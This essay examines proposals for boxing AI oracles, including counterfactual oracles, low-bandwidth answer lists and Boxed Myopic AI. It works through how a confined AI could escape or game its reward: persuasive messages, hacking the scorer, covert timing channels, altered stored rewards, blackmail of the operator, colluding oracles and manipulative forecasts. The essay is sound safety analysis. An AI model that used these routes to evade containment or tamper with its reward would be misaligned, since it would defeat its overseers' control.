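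The better reply is that a system would almost never produce such a message by chance. If it picked characters at random from 26 letters and a space, the chance of typing a particular 100-character message would be about 1 in 10¹⁴³. Even if a vast number of messages would work, the chance of typing any of them would be negligible. The objector conceded that nothing would push an ideal oracle towards escape messages. The estimate is less reassuring for a system that has learned from human writing, because its random attempts would be fluent sentences, and some of those might be persuasive by accident. An oracle that can only output a number is much less likely to persuade anyone this way.

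The objector's remaining complaint was that the design wasn't very original, since engineers already train many systems in a sealed environment and then use them with their settings more or less fixed. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) explains what the design adds. In supervised learning, a system learns from examples that come with correct answers. Here the correct answer must come from a process that the oracle's output can't affect. The people working it out may therefore see the question but not the oracle's reply, which stays in protected storage until the score is computed. The oracle also never stops learning, so it can adjust as the world changes, although Dai warned that it might perform very badly while it adjusts.

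The random selection is the most valuable part. In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a closely related scheme where people label a small random sample of cases because labelling every case would be impractical. Any case may be chosen for training, but only after the system has answered it. If the system can't predict which cases will be chosen, it can't distinguish the cases it trains on from the cases people use, so if it behaves well in training it must also behave well in use. An ordinary system that trains once on old data has no such guarantee.

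The guarantee also assumes that the box prevents the oracle from foreseeing the erasure as well as from causing it. If the oracle could read the random device before answering, it would forecast honestly whenever it saw that erasure was coming. In all other runs, its reward would be zero whatever it said, so it would have no reason to be honest in the only answers that people read. Its scores in the erasure runs would still look excellent. A simple precaution is to generate the random number after the oracle has committed to an answer.

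### Does the scoring system just become another box?

Dai originally argued that an oracle could not cheat if its output went only to an automatic system that measured the output's distance from the correct answer. Alex Turner, who led the work on power-seeking theorems, objected that the score comes from a physical machine, which the oracle's predictions can affect. He argued that making the machine very hard to hack has the same problems as boxing, since the designers are "still running a system that is looking for ways to hurt you". Dai asked whether the risk wasn't at least much smaller if the output was kept in storage and scored by a simple formula. That seems right, because an oracle has far less to exploit in a subtraction than in a human judge. But a smaller risk means only that the box is less likely to fail, while Dai's original argument was that the oracle could not cheat at all.

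Christiano argued in reply to Dai that gradient descent, the usual training method, wouldn't itself push the network towards hacking the scorer. It adjusts a network in small steps, each of which reduces its error on the examples it has seen. The danger is that it might produce a network with a goal of its own, which might favour hacking. Researchers use the term inner alignment for preventing such a mismatch between the network's goal and the training objective.

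Dai worked out that this would require somebody to examine how the network works inside. One possible network tries to reduce the true distance between its forecast and the correct answer, while another tries to reduce the number that the scoring machine displays. They behave identically until they have a chance to hack the machine, so nobody could distinguish them using a record of honest scores.

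Even the first of these networks isn't safe enough. It could reduce the true distance by changing the correct answer, for example by breaking out of the box and bankrupting the company whose profit it had forecast to be zero. Dai concluded that the training would have to produce an oracle that forecasts as if it had no influence on the correct answer, even when a hole in the box gives it some. He called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent", wondered whether it was feasible, and noted that he had changed his mind about his original argument.

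*Underspecification of Oracle AI* examines the same difficulty in oracles that learn from historical data. Several policies can reach the lowest possible error on the training examples yet behave differently in new situations. For example, one may forecast the real world and another a counterfactual one. The post suggests that a counterfactual policy is safer because it is a form of consequence-blindness, which means choosing answers without regard to their effects. While the box holds, the erasure rule gives an oracle no reward for considering those effects. If the box fails, safety depends on whether training has produced an oracle that ignores them anyway.

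## How does a short list of permitted answers protect us, and what does a leak add to it?

Unlike the counterfactual oracle, the low-bandwidth oracle still has a motive to escape, but nothing on its short list of permitted answers would get it out. Its safety depends on every listed answer being harmless and on the oracle having no way to send anything else.

### Drawing up the list

Armstrong and O'Rourke call the list *L*. The most extreme version contains only "yes" and "no", and they think it highly unlikely that either word would get the oracle released. For more general answers, they suggest estimating *K*, the length of the shortest message that could lead to escape, and allowing only messages shorter than that. The natural unit of length is the bit, a choice between two possibilities. A message of *k* bits can take 2^*k* values, so 5 bits allow 32 answers.

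In Armstrong's simulation with a built-in cheat at 2.5, the version of the oracle that could try 101 numbers found the cheat. Another version, limited to the 11 whole numbers from −5 to 5, settled on −2 in about half of its 1,000 trials and on −3 in the rest, with an average squared error of 1 either way. But the short list worked because the cheat happened to lie between two whole numbers. Allowing halves as well would have made a list of 21 numbers, which would have included both 2.5 and −2.5, the best honest answer, with an average squared error of 0.25.

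The reward must be episodic, meaning that the reward for each answer depends only on the run in which it is given. Ten yes/no answers together form one of 1,024 possible messages, although the operators judged only "yes" and "no". If the reward depends on what happens after the tenth answer, the oracle has a reason to choose its answers for the message they form. An oracle that tries only to maximize the reward for its current answer has no reason to begin a message that it could finish only in a later run.

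An episode can still be long for the low-bandwidth oracle, because it receives its reward after people have read its answer and acted on it. The counterfactual oracle stops running before anyone reads its answer. If an investor asks the low-bandwidth oracle which company's shares will do best over the next week, the episode lasts all week, and the box has to hold throughout because an escape on any day could still raise the reward.

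### Which questions suit it

The list defines part of the question and the reward defines the rest. For a list of companies, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest

R(*o*) = (|*L*| − *r*(*o*)) / (|*L*| − 1)

where |*L*| is the number of companies and *r*(*o*) is the final rank of the one the oracle named. With three companies, naming the best performer earns 1, naming the second earns 0.5 and naming the worst earns 0.

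Since people always see the answer, it may influence the result. The safest questions are those whose correct answer doesn't depend on anyone knowing it. Armstrong and O'Rourke also accept questions that are "top answer preserving", which means that announcing an answer may change the scores but doesn't change which answer is best. They add a blank answer, ∅, to the list and require that

argmax 𝔼(R(*o*′) | *o* = ∅) = argmax 𝔼(R(*o*′))

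Here "argmax" means the answer *o*′ on the list that gives the highest value. The left side is the best answer if people see only a blank, and the right side is the best answer if they see the answer itself.

Suppose that after a blank answer, company A's shares would rise 5% over the week, B's 4% and C's 1%. If naming a company adds half a percentage point to its rise, A is still the best answer, and the condition holds. If naming a company adds 2 points, B would rise 6% when named and overtake A, so naming B would also earn the full reward. If it adds 5 points, even C would finish first when named. Every answer would then earn the full reward, and the investor would learn nothing about which company had the best prospects.

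Some useful questions, such as which research project to fund, have no obvious correct answer even afterwards. *Contest*, a 2019 post in which Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle, gives an example. The oracle chooses one of a million AI safety projects, and the funders pick another at random and fund both. A year later, they reward the oracle if they judge its choice to be the better one. Their judgement can be entirely subjective, so they don't need to define a good project in advance.

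This flexibility also lets the oracle earn its reward by naming a project that will impress the funders without being any good. A commenter on *Contest* described a worse case. If a hostile AI is about to appear and one option on the list would stop it, the oracle may recommend a different option because it expects the hostile AI to give it the maximum reward. The oracle can therefore do harm through its choice even when every proposal on the list is sensible.

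### Splitting 1,024 answers between two oracles

Operators who trust only very short messages will want to combine several. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine operators who trust messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which needs 10 bits. The operators could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and a second oracle for the other 5.

This is safe if people can check the first half by itself. Suppose a health ministry has 1,024 candidate vaccines, in 32 families of 32. It asks the first oracle which family gives the best protection on average, runs a trial, issues the reward and shuts the oracle down. Then it asks the second oracle for the best vaccine in that family. The first oracle gains nothing from whatever happens after its own trial, so it has no reason to prepare the ground for the second. (The ministry may miss the best vaccine of all, if that one belongs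 to a mediocre family.)

Splitting a question between two oracles isn't safe if people can check only the complete answer. Suppose the question asks for the 10-bit code to a lock, and each oracle supplies five bits. Half the code opens nothing, so neither oracle can be rewarded until somebody combines the halves. Each could then supply half of a dangerous message, and both would benefit when somebody read the whole message. Even if each of the 32 possible half-messages is harmless, nobody has checked the 1,024 possible pairs.

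Checking the first half doesn't remove all the risk, because the second oracle can still look for an ending that makes the whole message dangerous. But it has only 32 endings to choose from, whereas two colluding oracles could choose from 1,024 complete messages. The operators should therefore take the first answer into account when they judge the second list.

### Why a few extra bits matter

The danger can grow quickly with message length. If each possible message has the same small probability *p* of being dangerous, the expected number of dangerous ones among 2^*k* messages is *p* × 2^*k*. In the table, *p* is one in a million and the messages are treated as independent.

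| Length | Possible messages | Expected number of dangerous messages | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 32 | 0.00003 | 0.003% |
| 8 bits | 256 | 0.0003 | 0.03% |
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 20 bits | 1,048,576 | 1.05 | 65% |

An oracle that searches for an escape needs only one dangerous message to exist, and at 20 bits there probably is one. A system that chose a 20-bit message at random would have only a one-in-a-million chance of sending it. Each extra bit doubles the number of messages the oracle can search.

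Treating danger as random is a simplification. Real messages have meanings, and people can remove the alarming ones from a short list. A long message is also probably more dangerous than a short one, because 5 bits can't contain a computer program or a detailed argument. Choosing among Armstrong's million projects takes about 20 bits, but the choice is much safer than an arbitrary 20-bit message if people have read all the proposals. The calculation is most useful for messages that nobody has read in advance, such as those sent through a leak.

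### Side channels and the confinement problem

A side channel is an unintended route by which information leaves the box. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) described how a customer might run somebody else's program on private data without letting it pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three groups, long before anyone applied the problem to oracles.

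The program might leak the data through storage, for example by writing it to a file that its owner reads later. It might also use a legitimate channel such as the bill for its services, which the owner has to see and whose amount could encode some of the data. Lampson thought a standard form of bill could cut this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". That would protect a customer with a large file of secrets, but tens of bits would be far too many for the oracle in the table.

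The third group is covert channels, which nobody intended to carry information. A program can send a signal by alternating between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, and another program on the same machine can detect the changes in speed. The signal may be faint and noisy, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code can make it reliable as long as the effect isn't zero.

An oracle could use its answering time in the same way. If it may give 32 answers and an observer can distinguish eight delays, it can send 32 × 8 = 256 possible messages. The delays add 3 bits to the original 5, and the expected number of dangerous messages rises eightfold. More precise timing would add more bits. An observer who recorded delays to the nearest thousandth of a second could distinguish 32,768 of them within 33 seconds, which would add 15 bits and bring the total to 20.

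A delay carries a message only if something outside responds to it. A reader who never looks at the clock may receive nothing, though a program that logs the times might pass them on. Removing the channel is easier than making sure that nothing responds to the delay. *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, a post on LessWrong, proposes a filter that accepts messages for ten minutes and always reports the result at exactly ten minutes. This fits Lampson's general principle that the customer should decide what goes into every such channel and the operating system should enforce that decision, slowing the program down if necessary.

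The principle works only for channels that somebody has found. Lampson doubted that there was any rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. For customers who can accept some leakage, he offered the less demanding option of limiting how much information each channel can carry.

Limits that suit ordinary secrets are much too loose for an oracle. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of the US Defense Department's criteria for secure computers, treats channels below one bit per second as acceptable in most settings. It also recommends being able to monitor any that exceed one bit in ten seconds. A channel at half a bit per second would meet the first limit, yet carry 20 bits in 40 seconds and about 300,000 bits in the week that the investor waits for her share prices. A slow leak from a large secret file may do little harm, but a low-bandwidth oracle needs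 a limit on the total bits per episode. Its operators can help by suspending the program as soon as it has answered, so that it cannot signal while they wait for the result.

### Can anyone estimate *K*?

Designers need a lower bound on *K*, a length below which no message is dangerous, but experiments tend to produce upper bounds. If a tester finds a 40-bit message that gets an oracle released, *K* is at most 40, though the tester may have missed a shorter one. A safe record with weak oracles doesn't give a lower bound either, since they may never recognise a dangerous message on their list.

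One way to get a lower bound is to examine every permitted message. At a minute each, 32 messages take about half an hour and 1,024 take 17 hours. A million would take one person almost nine years of full-time work. The examiners would also have to foresee where each message might lead, and an oracle more capable than its builders may predict consequences that they can't. For example, a company's name looks harmless to an examiner who doesn't know what buying the company would lead to.

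A safety margin helps if the estimate of *p* is moderately wrong. In the random model, the expected number of dangerous messages reaches 1 at about 20 bits when *p* is one in a million, and at about 10 bits when *p* is one in a thousand, so underestimating *p* a thousandfold lowers the threshold by only 10 bits. Even at the higher *p*, a 5-bit list would be fairly safe, with about a 3% chance of containing a dangerous message. The margin gives no protection if the oracle also has a side channel that carries 15 bits.

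*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) suggests low-stakes experiments in which a chess player receives advice from a program that plays better than the player does and may be deceptive. Experimenters could vary the length of its messages and whether the player can ask questions. Chess also shows that *K* depends on the reader. A typical position has around 30 legal moves, so naming one takes about 5 bits, and a single bad move can lose the game for a player who follows advice blindly. Such experiments could show how the danger changes as the skill gap widens, but they can't supply a value of *K* for a superintelligence, which could choose messages for their effects on the world beyond the chessboard.

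### How far yes/no answers can go

If nobody can estimate *K* with confidence, the cautious choice is to allow one bit per answer, but the total information released still grows quickly. If the oracle may also answer "undetermined", thirteen answers allow 3¹³, or about 1.6 million, combinations, which is more than 20 bits.

Operators can keep the runs separate by settling each reward before asking the next question, but this takes time. If each vaccine trial lasts a year, one 10-bit answer takes a year to score, two 5-bit answers take two years, and ten yes/no answers take ten years.

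Mathematical answers are quicker to check, because a computer can verify a proof at once. *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* describes a hostile AI that sends proofs to a filter, which tells people only whether it received a valid one. They ask whether there is a proof of length 1, then of length 2, and so on. Once they know the shortest length, they ask whether a proof of that length begins with 0, and continue bit by bit until they have the whole proof. This takes about two questions per bit, although the post claims that a cleverer method could extract a proof of length one trillion in about 80 questions. People end up with the alphabetically first of the shortest proofs, so an AI that always answers honestly has no choice over what they read.

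The filter can't detect a false "no". Suppose the only two proofs of the shortest length are 0110 and 1011. If the AI answers honestly, people find 0110. If it withholds its proof when they ask for one beginning with 0, they move on to 1 and find 1011. With many valid proofs, it could steer them towards one that contains a hidden message. The post relies on punishing any AI that fails to produce a proof and on using a new AI for each question. Its author later withdrew the scheme, writing that it "doesn't work at all", after commenters argued that the separate AIs might cooperate without exchanging messages.

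*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* develops a similar idea, which it credits to Christiano, that partly fixes this weakness. It uses interactive proofs, in which a simple checking program asks a powerful but untrusted system a series of partly random questions. The checker can then confirm a "no" as well as a "yes", with a tiny chance of error. In the example above, the AI could still fail to give a convincing answer, but it could no longer pass off a false "no" as true. The method works for every problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took, provided the AI can supply the proof.

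That still leaves the AI free to withhold answers, which the post considers a potentially fatal obstacle. By refusing some questions, the AI might steer people towards others, and so towards a dangerous plan. People could commit in advance to a rule for choosing each question, but the rule might keep them from following up anything useful they learned on the way. The post also accepts that people can't yet state most of the questions they care about in mathematical form. A checker can confirm that a computer chip meets its specification, but the health ministry can't ask for a formal proof that a vaccine will work, so it has to run the trial.

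## What does Boxed Myopic AI prove, and which part of the proof is the room?

The counterfactual and low-bandwidth oracles protect people by limiting which answers they read or how long those answers can be. Boxed Myopic AI (BoMAI) is a theoretical learning agent that can print long answers for a human operator, who reads them and sets the reward. The protection comes from a sealed room, which the operator shares with the agent and can't leave until the reward is final. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) prove in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* that, under certain assumptions, this agent eventually has no reason to seek power outside the room. "Asymptotically" means as the number of episodes grows without limit, and "unambitious" means that influencing the outside world would not help the agent earn reward.

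### One episode in the room

Suppose a cancer researcher wants a research proposal. She enters the room as the operator and starts an episode, and the door locks. At each step, the agent prints text on a screen, and she replies with text and a reward between 0 and 1. When she wants to leave, she presses a button. Before the door opens, the computer fills every remaining step of the episode with an empty message and a reward of zero. If an episode has ten steps and she gives 0.8 in each of the first six before leaving, the agent's total is 4.8, however good or bad the proposal later turns out to be. Each episode also has a time limit, and the next one can't begin until an operator enters and starts it.

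The operator is there to judge work that no program can score. Cohen and colleagues don't count her as a safety measure, and for simple tasks an automatic system could replace her. Their argument for safety has four steps:

1. The agent chooses its actions only to maximise reward in the current episode.
2. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and her leaving ends the episode.
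3. By then it has received all the reward it will get for that episode.
4. So changing the outside world can't help it earn more.

None of these steps limits the agent's intelligence, so the argument still holds for a more intelligent agent as long as the room works. A causal influence diagram, a graph of which events affect which, gives the same result because no path runs from the agent's action through the outside world to a reward in the same episode.

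But the four steps describe BoMAI's real situation, while BoMAI acts on what it believes its situation to be. It has to learn about that situation from experience, so most of the mathematics concerns what it will come to believe.

### How the agent learns

BoMAI starts with an enormous list of world-models. Each is a program that predicts what the operator will type, and what reward she will give, after any sequence of actions. Every model has a starting weight, and Bayes' rule updates the weights as evidence comes in:

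w(ν | *h*) ∝ w(ν) × P(*h* | ν)

Here ν is a world-model, *h* is the record of everything that has happened so far, and P(*h* | ν) is the probability of that record under the model. At the start of each episode, the agent takes the model with the highest weight and plans the actions that this model predicts will earn the most reward before the episode ends.

An agent that only ever follows its best current model may never discover that something else works better, but experimenting can be dangerous. In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (Cohen, 2019), a forum post that offered prizes for good objections, Cohen warned that the automatic methods of exploration he had considered would lead an agent to try killing everyone, just to check whether that brought reward. BoMAI therefore explores by handing over to a human mentor, a different person from the operator, who chooses every action in some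 episodes. The probability of such an episode is

*p* = min(1, η × IG)

where IG is the amount of information the agent expects to gain from the mentor's episode and η is a constant.

The agent begins with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn. Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the sum of *p*² over all episodes has a finite expected value, so the agent calls on the mentor less and less. The sum could still be huge, since their upper limit on its expected value is η times the uncertainty in the agent's starting beliefs, divided by the product of the starting weights of the true world-model and the true mentor-model. With η = 1, an uncertainty of 100 and starting weights of one in a million each, the limit is 10¹⁴.

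Boxed Myopic AI also proves that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would, and expects the agent to do far better. Both proofs need the Prior Support assumption, that the true models of the world and the mentor are on the agent's lists. If the lists contain every possible program, this amounts to assuming that some program could simulate the world, including its random events.

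### Why sealing the room isn't enough

When the door opens, the rewards for the episode have already been set, but they are stored in a computer's memory, and Cohen and colleagues point out that somebody could change them later. An advanced agent might therefore consider tricking the operator into starting a chain of events that eventually raises the stored rewards.

Two world-models can fit a record of honest rewards equally well but lead the agent to different actions, as with the two networks that Dai compared. In the first model, the agent's reward is the number that the operator types. In the second, it is the number that the memory eventually holds. Suppose the operator would give a sound proposal 0.8 and a strange one 0.3, but the strange one would lead somebody to overwrite the 0.3 with a 1 after she leaves. An agent that uses the first model prints the sound proposal. An agent that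 uses the second prints the strange one, even though the room has never leaked.

Cohen and colleagues deal with this by giving a lower starting weight to models that use more memory during an episode. Each model can use unlimited memory between episodes but only ℓ cells during one, and its starting weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.1, a model that needs ten extra cells starts with a weight ten billion times lower.

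During an episode, the typed-reward model has to simulate only the room. It can leave the outside world frozen until the episode ends, and only then compute what happened there. The overwritten-reward model has to predict the reward before the episode ends, so it must simulate in advance what the operator will do after she leaves. That should take more memory, which the penalty counts against the model.

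The room therefore matters to the proof in two ways. It makes influencing the outside world useless to the agent, and it means that an accurate model can leave out the outside world until the episode ends. If outside events could affect the room during an episode, even the true model would have to include them, and it might lose its memory advantage.

### What the theorem says

A world-model is benign if the rewards it predicts don't depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in the same episode. The typed-reward model is benign, but the overwritten-reward model isn't. Formally, the predicted rewards must match, for every possible sequence of actions, some real-world quantity that doesn't depend on such events.

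The second main assumption, Space Requirements, says that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory during an episode than the true model does. From this, Cohen and colleagues prove the Eventual Benignity theorem:

lim(β→0) P(from some episode onwards, the agent always uses a benign model) = 1

In words, designers can make this outcome as probable as they like, short of certainty, by choosing a small enough β.

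The proof combines three facts. The agent's model eventually becomes and stays accurate. By Space Requirements, any accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true model. And if β is small, the agent probably ends up using only models that need no more memory than the true one. Once all three hold, the agent's model must be benign.

The third fact depends on the starting weights. If the true model starts with *c* times the combined weight of all the models that use more memory, the probability that those models keep regaining first place forever is less than 1/*c*. In a simple version of the prior, where the rest of the formula gives the true program a weight of one in a billion, *c* = 1,000 requires a β of about one in a trillion. Nobody knows the real weight of the true program, so nobody can calculate a safe β. A tiny β also slows learning, because a model that needs one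 extra cell must make the agent's whole record a trillion times more probable before the agent will adopt it.

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) refines the penalty by also counting a program's internal states as memory, because a program can store information in them.

### How good is the evidence about memory?

To support Space Requirements, Cohen and colleagues looked at ten simulated control tasks from OpenAI Gym, a collection for testing learning agents. They measured a task's size by how many numbers describe its state, and an agent's memory by the width of the widest layer in its neural network. For each task, they took the smallest network among the agents that scored above the median.

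Larger tasks generally went with larger networks. The smallest task, with two numbers, used a network of width 20, and the two largest, with 24 numbers each, used widths of 400 and 1,600. The pattern is uneven, since a task with three numbers needed a width of only 8, and the two largest tasks are versions of the same walking problem. Cohen and colleagues say that these data are inconclusive and mostly meant to show that researchers can test the assumption.

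The evidence for Space Requirements, the assumption the theorem needs, is weak. The assumption covers every accurate model that isn't benign, and a trend across a few unrelated tasks can't rule out exceptions. Cohen and colleagues propose a better test, which would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it.

In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, David Krueger suggested how an exception might arise. The researcher will think about what might happen outside the room when she decides on a reward, so a model that predicts her well may have to represent those thoughts. A model that isn't benign could reuse them in its simulation of the outside world. Cohen replied that the researcher wouldn't imagine everything such a model needs. They were discussing an earlier version of the design that penalised computing time, but reusing her thoughts could also save a model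 memory.

### What the physical room takes for granted

Cohen and colleagues sketch how to build the room, and think a nation or a large company could easily afford it. The operator sits in a glass box, surrounded in turn by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum and a second concrete box inside a Faraday cage. The computer is in the inner concrete wall, where she can see its screen but can't reach its parts. She types by blocking laser beams with her hands. If the pressure rises in either near-vacuum, which would suggest a breach, the equipment erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure with her inside. Cohen and colleagues consider the operator's job much less dangerous than coal mining. To leave, she blocks a particular beam, which ends the episode, disarms the explosives, fills the near-vacuums with air and unlocks the doors.

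They list three physical assumptions:

- Information can travel only by waves in matter (such as sound), pieces of matter, light or gravitational waves.
- The operator can't start a nuclear reaction using only her body and clothes. This limits the energy she could put into a signal.
- She can't control any particles from her body that pass through glass.

The room also depends on working sensors, seals and doors, and on a formally verified operating system, meaning one with a mathematical proof that its code meets its specification. The hardest problem is the solid support that holds up the glass box, because vibrations can travel through it. Cohen and colleagues propose damping the vibrations and masking the rest with random noise, but they don't work out the damping in detail. They also consider neutrinos, which pass through almost everything. The operator's body blocks about one every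 few years, too few to send a useful message.

They argue that under these assumptions, engineers could keep the operator from sending out more than *X* bits per episode. This is weaker than the theorem's assumption, since the theorem's diagram allows no information out. The low-bandwidth oracle showed that a few extra bits can matter, so a real room would be safe only if *X* were small enough. Nobody has worked out how small that is.

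### Which failure breaks which step

| What goes wrong | Step that fails | What the agent could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Information leaves during an episode | 2 | It can cause outside events that raise its reward before the episode ends |
| Somebody alters the stored rewards | 3 | A low reward can become a high one after the operator leaves |
| The door opens before the rewards are fixed | 3 | It can send the operator out on an errand and collect reward when she returns |

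As with the counterfactual oracle, a leak is useful to the agent only if its effects reach the agent's reward before the episode ends, for example through an accomplice who changes the number in the computer's memory. A signal that doesn't affect the current reward could still do harm by accident, but the agent would have no reason to send it.

If the effects do get back, the theorem no longer applies, and it offers no weaker guarantee for a slightly leaky room. Real rewards would then depend on outside events that the agent had caused, so the true world-model would normally not be benign. The Space Requirements assumption could then hold only if the true model used more memory than itself, which is impossible.

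Altered memory also affects what the agent learns. Suppose the researcher typed 0.3 and somebody changed it to 1. The typed-reward model predicted badly, while the overwritten-reward model may have predicted well, so the evidence now favours the dangerous model. If the memory penalty makes the dangerous model a trillion times less probable than the typed-reward model, and each alteration is a thousand times more probable under the dangerous model, four alterations cancel the penalty. Cohen and colleagues rule this out by assuming that nobody has tampered with the computer running the algorithm.

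The third failure is the easiest to guard against because it depends only on the order of events. The computer has to fill in the zeros before the door unlocks, and engineers can build the lock to enforce that order.

Step 1 comes from the algorithm and doesn't depend on the room. It would fail for an agent that also cared about rewards to later copies of itself.

### What about the early episodes?

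Under the theorem, the agent uses only benign models from some episode onwards, but that episode could be the hundredth or the trillionth. In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Christiano commented that this kind of safety is easier to prove than Cohen had made it sound, because the proof assumes that nothing goes irreversibly wrong in the meantime. Another comment explained that it is easier because a dangerous model loses weight whenever it makes a wrong prediction, so it can cause trouble only a finite number of times, even without a special penalty. However, a single catastrophe among those times could do irreversible harm.

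Cohen answered that he wanted a proof in which the agent doesn't have to try dangerous actions to learn that they are useless. He also suggested letting the mentor choose every action for a fixed number of episodes at the start. He worked out that, under the proof he had then, this could make the agent benign when it first took control but would still leave a later period without a guarantee.

Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the early episodes would be safe too. The agent would quickly learn that opening the door brings no more reward, especially if the mentor demonstrated it. It would learn this well before it knew enough about the outside world, which it never observes directly, to make elaborate plans there. They admit that this argument is "hand-waving". It is plausible for crude plans, such as getting the operator to leave early, but it doesn't address the stored rewards,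 because until somebody alters the memory, the overwritten-reward model also predicts that an open door brings no more reward.

Dai raised a stranger problem about the early episodes. To predict the operator, the agent needs a program that predicts people, and one such program might simulate a simple universe in which intelligent beings evolve. These beings could work out that an agent is using their universe to make predictions. They might then predict the operator accurately until their program had the highest weight, which could take a long time, and then make a false prediction that led the agent to manipulate her for their benefit. Their program might start with a high weight because it is short. The rules of a simple universe can be very short, while a program that predicts people directly may be long.

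Cohen replied that beings who run a prediction method inside a simulated universe must be slower than the method alone, and the prior he was using at the time penalised slow programs. Christiano showed that a program could avoid most of this penalty by calculating its predictions in advance. Cohen conceded the point, gave a one-in-five chance that such beings would dominate his prior at some stage, and later replaced the prior. The memory penalty may not exclude them either, because it applies only to memory used during an episode, and the beings could plan between episodes. In the limit they do no harm, because a program that keeps making false predictions loses its weight, so this objection also concerns the time before the guarantee applies.

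### Answers that merely look good

BoMAI earns reward for convincing its operator, and a convincing answer may be wrong. Christiano thought this was the main obstacle to the design's usefulness, since people who relied on such answers would fall behind others whose AI advisers had fewer restrictions. In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Dai gave the example of an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether she needs emergency treatment. Even if she does, the agent does better by answering no, because a yes would send her out of the room and reduce its remaining rewards to zero. Ending the episode after a single reward would remove this motive, but the agent would still do best by giving whichever answer earned the highest reward.

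Cohen and colleagues reply that a wrong answer from an unambitious agent is not a catastrophe, so people can adjust the method until it works. If a proposal turns out to be faulty, a team can return to the room with a better understanding and ask for the best argument against the next proposal. Each round should make them better judges. Dai doubted that mistakes would always be harmless. An operator might leave the room convinced of an infectious and damaging idea, and every adjustment would give the agent another chance to produce one. Cohen thought this improbable, because the agent would not be aiming at any effect outside the room.

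The 2021 paper describes two variants that aim for correct answers. In the first, two agents argue opposite sides of a question in front of an operator in the same room, and both lose if the door opens early. In the second, the agent tries to make the operator better at predicting. At the end of an episode, she states her probability that some event will happen, and the agent's score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome. If the agent's explanation raises her probability from 50% to 90% and the event happens, its score improves from −0.69 to −0.11. The agent forecasts the outcome as though its own actions could not affect it, so it has no reason to rig the event. Cohen and colleagues say that this agent would still need the box, because without it the agent could raise its score by replacing the operator with a better forecaster.

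The paper treats blackmail as a more serious concern than wrong answers. The agent might threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward, and because it doesn't care about the outside world, it would have no reason to call off the threat. The paper gives two reasons why this isn't very worrying. The agent can act outside only through the operator, so she could defeat the threat by doing nothing when she leaves. And a threat of worldwide catastrophe is probably not the most believable one available. The first reason is weaker than it looks, because the paper accepts that she might act for the agent without knowing it. She can refuse to follow instructions, but she can't do nothing for the rest of her life, and she may not know which of her actions would carry out the threat.

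### A design that nobody can run

BoMAI is a mathematical object that no computer could run, because it would have to simulate the whole world and compare that simulation with a vast number of alternatives. Cohen and colleagues compare it to minimax, a theoretical method for choosing game moves by considering every possible reply. Minimax is impractical for a game like chess, but it came before practical programs such as AlphaZero, which taught itself to play chess and Go at a superhuman level.

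Engineers could copy the room, the short episodes and the zero rewards before the door opens, but the memory penalty would be much harder to copy. BoMAI has an explicit list of world-models, and its designers can set a weight for each one. Today's neural networks have no such list, so their designers would need another way to show that a network had learned to predict the typed reward rather than the stored one.

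## Which dangers remain even if the box is perfect?

Suppose every boxing assumption holds, so no signal leaks out, nobody can tamper with the scoring system, and the shutdown always works. An oracle could still contribute to a disaster. People might act on a harmful answer, or several oracles might influence one another through the answers people read. Training might produce an oracle whose goals extend beyond its current run. People might also open the box themselves. A stronger box would prevent none of this, so engineers need to identify the kind of failure before they repair anything. For example, they should look for a leak if an investor's erased forecast got out, but not if she lost her money by following a forecast that the design let her read.

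### Answers that do harm

An oracle can give a correct answer to somebody who means harm. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* cites Bostrom's warning that an oracle would give its operator immense power even if it worked as intended. The remedy is to control who may ask questions and what they may ask.

Well-meaning readers can also go wrong. The essay takes from Armstrong the point that a summary of a plan may leave out a serious drawback or make it sound attractive. People also check a system's answers less as they come to trust it. Some answers are harmless one at a time but harmful together. A navigation app such as Waze only suggests routes, but when thousands of drivers follow them, they can make traffic in an area much worse. A short list of approved answers wouldn't prevent this, because each route is safe for a single driver.

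### Predictions that steer a decision

An oracle that predicts the results of several possible actions can influence which one people choose. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. If the oracle must give a single number, it scores best by announcing exactly 70%, because the patient then gets no extra care and the true risk of 90% is fairly close to the forecast. Any higher number would trigger the care, cut the risk to 20% and make the forecast badly wrong.

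The hospital could instead ask for two predictions, one with extra care and one without, but it can check only the prediction for the treatment it chooses. The oracle can truthfully report a 90% risk without extra care and falsely report an even higher risk with it. The hospital then withholds the care, the oracle is scored on the true prediction, and nobody tests the false one. The lie raises the oracle's expected score because the outcome is easier to predict at a 90% risk than at 20%, the true risk with extra care. If the score is the logarithm of the probability that the oracle gave to the actual outcome, an accurate forecast scores −0.33 on average at a 90% risk and −0.50 at a 20% risk.

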